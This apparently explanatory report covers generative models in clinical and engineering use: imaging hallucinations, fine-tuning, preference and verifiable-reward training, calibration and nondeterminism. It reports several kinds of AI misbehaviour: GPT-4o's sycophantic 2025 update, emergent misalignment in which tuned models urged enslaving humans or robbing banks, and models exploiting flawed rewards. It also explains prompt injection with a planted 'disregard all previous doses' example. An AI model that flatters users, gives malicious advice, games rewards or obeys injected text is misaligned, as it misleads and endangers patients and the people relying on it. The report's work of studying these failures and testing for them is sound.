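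*AR-Omni* (2026) merges the media further by converting text, images and speech into one stream of tokens. A single transformer predicts the next token, whatever its medium, with no diffusion model attached. The paper reports that the model's images are still worse than those of diffusion systems. This gives developers a reason to keep separate image modules for now, so a product that looks like one model may contain several, each of which can fail in different ways.

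Combining media in one network can also remove a place to check for errors. When a hospital uses a separate speech recogniser, staff can compare its transcript with the recording. A network that turns audio tokens directly into a spoken answer may not produce a transcript. If the answer contains the wrong dose, an assessor can't easily tell whether the model misinterpreted the question or answered it incorrectly, and would have to test the model with recordings whose contents are already known.

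### Detail that nobody observed

All of these models fill gaps with what is likely. This suits an illustration, but a scan is supposed to record one particular body. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) point out that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail that the device did not measure. A trained model fills in the missing measurements with patterns from other people. Conventional faults, such as streaks, are usually easy to recognise, but a false loop of bowel looks real and may be detectable only by comparison with a reference image. A clinic that uses the model to avoid a full scan will not have that image. Granstedt and colleagues add that a device with fewer serious errors than its predecessor could still do more harm if those errors are so plausible that clinicians miss them.

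In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, another FDA team (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors in CT images restored by a model. The team reduced the images to a quarter of their resolution in each direction, which left one value for every 16 pixels, and used the model to fill in the rest. They trained it on images from six patients and tested it on 188 images from a seventh. Software divided each restored image into 64 patches and compared each patch with the original at different levels of detail, from broad shapes to fine edges. It flagged a patch when the two stopped matching at too coarse a level. The team set the cutoff for "too coarse" using false structures, including plaque-like spots and indentations, they had marked by hand in five images.

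The software flagged 451 of 12,032 patches (3.7%) on images processed in the same smooth style as the training data, and 787 (6.5%) on a sharper version of the same scans. That is between two and four suspect patches per image. Kc and colleagues attribute the increase to the mismatch with the training data. But a second model, which they describe as trained on sharp scans, also did worse on the sharp test images (7.5%, against 4.2% on the smooth ones), so part of the explanation may be that sharp images are harder to restore.

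These rates depend on the threshold, and experts did not confirm every flagged patch. The software also missed some false structures that the team could see. Because there was only one test patient, the figures are little help in judging how the rate varies between people. The models were generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, not diffusion models. Diffusion has produced similar faults, however. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* shows an example from PET, which maps activity in the body with a radioactive tracer. AI noise removal created false lesions in the scan.

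Joshi and colleagues tested whether errors in synthetic contrast images would affect treatment, which counting false patches does not measure. Four radiologists compared synthetic and real contrast images for 40 patients. In 30.0% of the 160 assessments, they judged that relying on the synthetic image would have led to a major change in the patient's management. That figure covers faint or missing enhancement as well as invented detail. The paper emphasises the other 70%, which is encouraging for patients who cannot have the injection, but a 30% rate of major changes means the method is still far from replacing the real scan.

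The team also ran its model ten times per image with different noise and mapped in colour the areas where the results differed. When this map lowered a radiologist's confidence, the radiologist asked for a real contrast scan 88% of the time. However, readers found cases in which the map showed high confidence and the image was wrong. Ten runs of one model share the same parameters and missing data, so they can all produce the same error.

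*Deep Learning Superresolution for 7T Knee MR Imaging* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some contrary evidence. Three radiologists looked for invented or missing abnormalities in sharpened knee scans and found none. The task was easier than the CT one, since the model had to double the resolution rather than quadruple it, and its squared-error training favours safe averages over sharp guesses. The sharpened images looked better but brought little diagnostic benefit. Among the ten participants who had surgery, sensitivity for cartilage defects was 69% with the sharpened images and 62% with the originals, not a significant difference.

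Appearance is generally a poor guide. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists who did not know which images were real recognised only 45.0% of the synthetic ones (2,306 of 5,120 readings). Automatic quality scores can also mislead. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the pix2pix model tied for the best score on a standard measure of structural similarity. But when software trained on real contrast images outlined the tumours in pix2pix's images, the overlap with the true outlines was only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for scans without contrast and 0.68 for real contrast images. Buyers should therefore ask for results on the clinical task itself.

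### Keeping to physical constraints

Generated content may also have to obey physical laws. A plan for a power grid is unusable, however realistic it looks, unless supply matches demand and losses at every moment. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard diffusion suits such tasks badly because it destroys structure with noise and rebuilds it by a random process that does not keep the intermediate states feasible. Developers often steer or correct the result along the way, but the paper argues that this is harder to certify than a deterministic flow, whose path an engineer can replay and whose velocities can, in principle, respect the constraint from the start.

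The argument confuses the generator's path through noisy drafts with the path described by the finished plan. The drafts control nothing, so it does no harm if they break a conservation law. The finished plan must obey the law at every moment it covers, and ordinary software can check that. Dai and colleagues would reply that the generator then only makes proposals and the safety comes from the checker. That seems right, and for many uses this arrangement may be enough. Determinism alone doesn't guarantee a feasible plan either, since a flow with a badly learned velocity will produce the same infeasible plan every time. Dai and colleagues present flows as a design pattern and don't claim that they perform better in practice.

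Some researchers build constraints into training. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Khalafi and others that adds a penalty that grows while the model violates a constraint, and that can guarantee compliance with certain types of constraint. Dai and colleagues note that most such work concerns preferences about content rather than physical balances or capacity limits.

In medical imaging, the most useful constraint on a model's output is often agreement with the scanner's measurements. Suppose a scanner recorded an average brightness of 0.50 over four pixels, and a model outputs 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.55. Subtracting 0.05 from each restores agreement. But many other patterns, including four pixels of 0.50, have the same average, so the correction can't show whether the bright spot is real. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction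 with DynamicDPS* (2025) applies a constraint of this kind while enhancing MRI scans, and reports no visible hallucinations in two real scans. Because standard quality scores may miss hallucinations, the paper also compares the volumes of brain structures in the enhanced images with reference values, which can reveal a structure that looks normal but is the wrong size.

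## Tuning a trained model for use

A newly trained text model continues documents. Given a patient's record and the words "write the medication list", it might produce the list, but it might also produce another instruction or the next patient's record, because each of these follows similar text somewhere on the web. Tuning makes the list the likely continuation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers tune ChatGPT, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

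### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as the initial training. Each example pairs a prompt with an ideal answer, written by a person or an existing model, and the software usually calculates the loss only on the answer. If a pharmacist writes a 200-token list as the answer, the model gets 200 small corrections towards the list's content, layout and wording.

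Tuning quickly changes the form of the output. The model starts to answer the request, keeps to the house style and stops at the end of the list. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that tuning mainly teaches a model which output formats to use.

Example answers are a poor way to add facts. Suppose the pharmacist remembers that a patient's dose changed last week, and writes 10 where the record has 5. Minimising the loss then makes the model more likely to write "10", and after hundreds of such examples the model has learned that a list may contain doses that are not in the record. The loss also doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. Perhaps ten of the 200 tokens are doses, and an unlikely dose adds no more to the loss than an equally unlikely heading.

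### Learning from human preferences

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. In preference tuning, a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

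With scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. If the labeller picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so −7.0 and −8.0 also give 73%. A reward model can therefore rank two medication lists correctly even if its scores don't show that both are dangerous.

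Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards high scores. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose A and B were equally likely before tuning and were the only possible answers. After tuning, the model writes A 73% of the time at β = 1, which matches the labellers, and 98% of the time at β = 0.25. At the lower value, the model almost always follows a preference that a quarter of the labellers did not share. Preference tuning also can't supply knowledge that the labellers lacked. If they could not tell whether 5 or 50 was the right dose, they will have chosen the tidier list.

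Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Here p₀ is the probability of an answer before tuning, p is the probability now, and σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−x):

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) / p₀(B))])

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If tuning doubles the probability of the preferred answer A and halves that of B, the loss at β = 0.5 falls to 0.41. But it would fall by the same amount if A's probability halved and B's dropped to an eighth. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work in which long DPO training did make even the preferred answers less likely. DPO is simpler and takes less compute than training a reward model, but it depends just as heavily on what the labellers could judge.

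### Learning from answers that a program can check

For some tasks a program can replace the labeller. It checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known result, or compiles generated code and runs tests on it. The reward is 1 if the answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

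In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the software gives each attempt a value of (reward − group average) / group standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Training then makes the tokens of the two right attempts, valued at +1.73, more likely and those of the other six, valued at −0.58, less likely. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs new ways of reasoning for these unsolved problems.

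Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined what such training changes in a 4-billion-parameter model. On 120 problems from a US mathematics competition, the training raised the share of right answers from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then had the untuned model write the answers, but inserted the tuned model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untuned model start with "Alright", as the tuned model usually does, recovered 35% by itself. So the untuned model already had most of the ability to solve these problems, and tuning changed a small number of token choices that affected the rest of the answer.

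Researchers disagree about whether this holds in general. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), tuned models do better when each model gets one attempt, but untuned models overtake them when each gets tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve. But *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which tuning occasionally produced correct solutions that the untuned model could not, and the curriculum paper argues that a graded sequence of problems can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Much of this evidence comes from small open models and may not apply to the much larger training runs of commercial laboratories.

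The dispute matters more to an engineer who asks a model twenty times for ways a pump could fail than to a pharmacist who reads one draft, because a model that is more often right on the first attempt may also repeat the same few ideas when asked again.

*CAPE* (2025) notes that the method also requires a known right answer for every training example, although in fields such as medicine a second model can do the checking if experts have written reference answers. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) adds that fixed rules do not scale to complex tasks and that models can exploit faults in hand-made rewards. Pump code that keeps the motor running on an empty reservoir would still earn a reward of 1 if no test covered that case.

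### Choosing between prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

A hospital or manufacturer usually starts with a model that has already been trained and tuned, and has to decide how much more to change. The organisation can write better prompts, add retrieval or tune the parameters again.

The choice between retrieval, prompting and fine-tuning depends largely on what is wrong with the outputs. If the model lacks a fact, particularly one that changes, retrieval is normally better, because a pharmacist can replace an outdated dosing guide in minutes but cannot find and remove the old dose from the model's parameters. If the model has the facts but produces the wrong format, a clearer prompt with two or three examples may be enough. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a stable, repetitive task where prompting has already failed.

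Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. The usual software keeps about 16 bytes of working data for each one, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least fourteen processors with 80 gigabytes each. Light fine-tuning avoids most of this by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition. The best-known form is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses

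W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scaling factor and A and B are two narrow tables. For a W of 8,000 by 8,000, which holds 64 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 has a B of 8,000 by 16 and an A of 16 by 8,000. Together they hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The frozen model takes about 140 gigabytes, and the adapter's own training data takes little more. An engineer can also switch the adapter off and compare the outputs with and without it.

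Tuning takes little computing time compared with the staff time needed to prepare the examples. Suppose a hospital tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. By the approximation used earlier for training, this takes 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, equivalent to about two hours on one modern processor. If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to write and check each example, preparing them all takes 500 hours. The hospital also has to test the tuned model, and test it again whenever it retunes.

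| Method | Cost | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Days of staff time; slightly more computing per request | Test cases only | The model does not always follow its instructions |
| Retrieval | Building and maintaining a document store; longer prompts | Current, approved documents | A missing or outdated document leads to a well-written wrong answer |
| Light fine-tuning | Mostly expert time; a few processors for hours | Hundreds to thousands of checked examples | Faults in the examples change behaviour outside the task |
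| Full fine-tuning | The same expert time, many more processors, and a complete model to store | Thousands of examples, with general ones mixed in | The model loses earlier skills or safety behaviour |

Another risk of fine-tuning a commercial model is that the supplier may withdraw it. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to the service on 7 May 2026, and active customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. Tuned models work only until OpenAI shuts down the underlying model, which for GPT-4.1 is on 14 January 2027. A hospital with a tuned GPT-4.1 would therefore lose it eight days after losing the ability to tune a replacement through OpenAI. Tessl, a software vendor, contrasts the closure with OpenAI's 2025 advice to businesses, which compared fine-tuning to a tailored suit. An organisation that tunes a model with published parameters on its own machines avoids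 this problem, but has to do the maintenance itself.

### An update that agreed too much

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users soon found the model uncritically praised virtually any idea. OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

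The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example of how this could happen, the main signal gives an honest correction 1.0 and flattering agreement 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 1.0. If the ratings have a weight of 30%, the correction scores 0.76 and agreement 0.58. At 50%, the correction scores 0.60 and agreement 0.70.

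OpenAI's automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for over-agreement and released the update because of these good results. It has since said that it will treat such problems as grounds for stopping a release. The trial was unlikely to catch the over-agreement because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like answers that agree with them.

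In professional work, a sycophantic tool would abandon a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it, or find merit in every proposal. A hospital can test for this by asking two versions of a question with the same patient record, one saying the doctor believes the dose is 5 mg and the other saying 50 mg. The tester counts how often the answer matches the doctor's belief instead of the record. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users can't rely on release notes to know when to repeat the test.

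### Narrow tuning with broad effects

Tuning on one task can also change behaviour on others that seem unrelated. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. It also gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended enslaving humanity or hiring a killer. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gives a rate of 50% for GPT-4.1. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

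Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this effect with subjects closer to safety-critical work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time, then asked each tuned model 44 unrelated questions. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly malicious, but correct ones did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model tuned on bad car-maintenance advice that suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to overlook them.

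The size of the effect varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of only 4.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model tuned on bad medical advice. The effect was strongest on questions that the untuned model represented similarly to the tuning examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from those examples and harmfulness. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as presenting advice as code, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. These scores came from an automatic judge that agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60), so small differences mean little.

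A hospital would not deliberately tune a model on bad advice, so the results for ordinary data matter more, and they conflict. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, and the most downvoted caused more. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers and found that the outcome depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. An archive of old medication lists is a similar mixture, because some of the doses have been superseded.

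Keeping the adapter small does not prevent the effect, which Rao and colleagues produced with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible. They also doubt the claim that the damage is easy to repair. Wang and colleagues had used 120 examples of secure code to restore a model tuned on insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similar recovery after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further risky examples could misalign the model again.

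A user would probably notice a callous, reckless or bizarre answer to an ordinary question, perhaps one outside the tool's normal task. Tests on medication lists alone could miss the problem, and so could a standard safety benchmark. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal when they tested a tuned model on harmful requests, because it mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. It is more useful to ask the model everyday questions, many times each, before and after tuning, and to include some that match the subject and format of the tuning data. The wording should also vary, because Li and colleagues found that adding random tokens to the end of a question could shift a misaligned model's average harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100.

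### Forgetting

Tuning can also remove skills. The loss is computed only on the tuning examples, so it does not penalize the model for losing an ability that those examples do not use. If all 2,000 of the hospital's examples concern adults with complete records, tuning may make the model worse at handling children's doses or less likely to ask about a missing weight. Mixing general examples into the tuning data helps. Tuning with low-rank adapters usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though the model also tends to learn less.

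A model can also forget its safety behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning on harmless data weakened this behaviour, and suggest that forgetting may contribute to emergent misalignment. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that misalignment rose about as much when they repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. That version had little safety training to forget.

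After tuning, the tool might give a pharmacist a list that looks complete, based on a record it would previously have flagged as incomplete. To detect forgetting, the hospital needs scores from before and after tuning on a fixed set of tasks from outside the tuning data, including incomplete records and requests the model should refuse. The average score on the main task will not show the loss, and may well rise.

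### Loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Training encourages this by pulling the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, but reward-based tuning has a different optimum. Suppose 100 records are so poorly written that the model cannot tell them apart, and the right dose is "5" for 80 of them, "10" for 15 and "50" for the other 5. If a right answer earns 1, always writing "5" earns 0.80 on average, "10" earns 0.15 and "50" earns 0.05. Putting these rewards into the earlier formula with β = 0.25 raises the probability of "5" from 0.80 to 0.98. The drafts are right more often than before, but the model now gives "5" a probability of 0.98 when it is right 80% of the time.

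OpenAI measured such a change in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before tuning and 7.4 points after. The model is now more than three years old, and these figures describe its internal probabilities, which can differ from the confidence it expresses in words.

Tuning has a related effect on newer reasoning models, whose answers begin in fewer different ways. In the competition experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found an average of 15.6 different openings among 16 answers from the untuned model and 3.2 among 16 from the tuned one. Varied openings are not the same as calibrated confidence, but the result suggests that repeated runs of a tuned model may agree because tuning made them alike, so their agreement may be weak evidence that an answer is correct. The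 effect isn't inevitable, because a developer can also reward a model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy, or for declining to answer.

A poorly calibrated tool may sound equally sure about common and rare medicines, or report 95% confidence for nearly everything. To measure calibration, a tester asks the tool several hundred questions with known answers, groups its answers by stated confidence, and compares each group's confidence with the share that was right. If answers marked 95% are right only 80% of the time, and only low-confidence drafts go to a pharmacist, one in five of the drafts marked 95% will be wrong and go unchecked.

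## Generating text and code, and why the same request can give different answers

A pharmacist who asks a model twice for one patient's medication list may get two different lists, even though the model's parameters stay fixed during generation. Some of this variation is deliberate, some comes from rounding in the arithmetic, and some comes from changes that the hospital can't see.

### From the request to the prompt

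When the pharmacist types "Write the medication list for this patient", the tool's software adds the request to a prompt that also contains the vendor's standing instructions, the patient's record, any earlier turns of the conversation and some reference documents. A tokeniser then turns the whole prompt into one long sequence of tokens for the model.

Retrieval supplies the reference documents. In a common design, the hospital splits its dosing guides into short passages in advance, and a small network turns each passage into a vector. When a request arrives, the software turns the request into a vector too, ranks the passages by similarity to it and adds perhaps the top five to the prompt. The ranking doesn't account for authority or date, so a superseded guide can rank above its replacement. A badly placed split can also separate a table of doses from the heading that marks them as per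 kilogram.

A generative model receives instructions and documents as tokens in one sequence. A well-written conventional program keeps commands apart from data, so nothing in a patient's record can change what it does with the dose field. Developers of generative models add markers to show where each part of the sequence begins, and tuning makes the model more likely to follow the parts marked as instructions, but no mechanism enforces this. For example, if a doctor wrote "disregard all previous doses" about one medicine in a discharge letter, the model may apply the sentence to the whole list. Somebody could also plant such a sentence on purpose, an attack called prompt injection.

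A standing instruction is therefore a weak safety barrier. Telling the model "Never list a dose that is not in the record" only makes such a dose less likely. A check in ordinary code, outside the model, can block it.

### From probabilities to text

Once the model has computed its probabilities for the next token, the software has to choose one. Temperature, T, changes how strongly that choice favours the likely tokens:

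P_T(token) = P(token)^(1/T) / (sum of P^(1/T) over all tokens)

In the medication example, "5" has a probability of 0.80, "10" has 0.15 and "50" has 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing by their total, 0.665, gives "50" a new probability of 0.004.

| Temperature | "5" | "10" | "50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
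| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 15% |

The tenfold overdose is about 40 times as likely at the highest of these settings as at the lowest. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead, which is called greedy decoding. But a low temperature only favours tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, whether or not they are correct. If this patient's correct dose were 50 mg, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the chance of a correct draft from 5% to 0.4%.

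Another setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold. The threshold is typically 0.99 or 0.999 for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A threshold that high removes thousands of tokens that would make the sentence meaningless, but it keeps all three doses. A threshold of 0.90 would remove "50" and leave "5" with an 84% chance and "10" with a 16% chance.

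Users of many recent models can't change these settings. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that the service ignores temperature and top-p. Developers who posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* got an error message when they tried to set the temperature. The error is safer, because without it a hospital whose procedures specify "temperature 0" could rely for months on a setting that does nothing.

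Developers can also restrict the format of the output. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes how a developer can supply a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. At each step, the software gives a probability of zero to any token that would break the rules and chooses among the others. A rule that requires a number followed by "mg" prevents a rambling answer, but 5 mg, 10 mg and 50 mg all satisfy it. A tighter rule could allow only doses that appear in the record. A grammar can also guarantee that the code for a pump is well formed, but not that its flow limit is right.

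A fixed format can cause an error. If the record contains no dose and the format has no option for "not recorded", the model has to write a number.

After choosing a token, the software adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model outputs a token that marks the end. Each token affects the ones that follow, so one different token can lead to a different document. If the draw gives "50", for example, the model continues the list from there and might add a note about monitoring that suits a high dose. In code, using "<" instead of "<=" in a limit check is a one-character difference, but it may alter what the pump does at exactly the maximum rate.

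### Reasoning text and tool calls

Reasoning models generate their working in the same way, one token at a time, before they answer, so the answer depends on the working as well as the prompt. This often helps, because the model can copy out the doses in the record before it writes the list. But the working also adds hundreds or thousands of tokens, and two runs can diverge at any of them.

According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model's responses can start with reasoning blocks whose text the interface leaves out by default. A hospital investigating a wrong dose may therefore have the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning text.

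A model can't open a database by itself. Instead, it outputs a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, such as a patient number. Ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and starts the model again. An agent works by repeating this loop.

Whether the model calls a tool depends on token probabilities. It might look up a maximum dose in one run and write one from patterns in its training data in the next, and a reader couldn't tell which from the finished list. Some interfaces let a developer force a tool call, but Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5.5 rejects such requests with an error. If a lookup has to happen every time, the hospital's code should perform it first and put the result in the prompt.

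### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

Even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, the same prompt often gives different text because the probabilities differ slightly from run to run.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result in this example.

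Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes between runs. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel, in an order that depends on how it schedules them. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. Its example program multiplies the same two tables of random numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and gets the same result each time. The company adds that a language model's calculations normally include no step whose result depends on which part of the processor finishes first.

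Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation to server load instead. A server groups requests from different users into a batch, and its software divides up the sums in a way that is fast for a batch of that size. The pharmacist's request may share a batch with three others in the morning and thirty in the afternoon. The software then adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Software is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

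Tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs of the same question diverged at a single word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. If a smudged record made "5" and "10" almost equally probable, other people's use of the server could determine which dose the pharmacist sees.

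Rounding also affects random sampling. A seed fixes the random numbers, as it does for images, but the software compares them with the model's probabilities, which rounding can change. For example, if the random number is 0.799 and "5" covers the range from 0 to 0.80, the software picks "5". If rounding lowers the top of that range to 0.798, the same seed gives "10".

### How much the answers vary, and what repeatability costs

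Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so the first difference was harmless, but the texts kept diverging after it. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

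The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The company had not seriously tried to make either batch-invariant version fast.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published at NeurIPS, Yuan and colleagues examined whether such differences affect test scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. In BF16, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

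People usually quote this study's figure of a 9% variation in accuracy. That figure is the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups for one reasoning model on a competition with only 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Most of the divergence therefore changed the wording or the working but had little effect on the score. The two models without reasoning varied less, by under 2 points even on the small set. Yuan and colleagues did not test very large models.

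In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server with standard settings, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. That share is small, but a similar rate would matter to a pharmacist, because about one list in forty would depend on how busy the server was.

Higher precision is one remedy, but running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and time, according to Yuan and colleagues. As a compromise, they store the parameters in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

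The other remedy is batch-invariant software, which two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer as an option, but it has slowed them considerably. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token in their repeatable modes as they normally do. Their own system, which fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long after tuning for each workload. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of batches, and produced 15% to 324% more output in the same time than batch-invariant software. If these results hold on other providers' systems, speed will become a weaker reason not to offer repeatable output.

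A setting with "deterministic" in its name may not give repeatable results, so it still needs testing. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared models' raw scores bit by bit under different conditions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four vLLM and SGLang configurations meant to be repeatable matched every time. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, all four failed in every type of test. When the server divided the prompt into pieces of different sizes, vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. A mismatch in the raw scores doesn't always change the text, and Qin and colleagues say it is not necessarily a bug.

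### Changes in wording, documents and software

Perfectly repeatable arithmetic only helps if the prompt is the same. "Write the medication list" and "List this patient's current medicines" are different token sequences, so they give different probabilities. The assembled prompt can also change even when the request stays the same, for instance if the software inserts the date or sorts the record's entries differently.

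Retrieved documents are another source of variation. Suppose the passage with the correct dosing rule ranks fifth of the five that reach the prompt. If somebody adds a new guide to the store and one of its passages ranks fourth, the rule drops to sixth and is left out of the prompt. The answer may now be wrong, even though the request, the patient's record and the model are unchanged.

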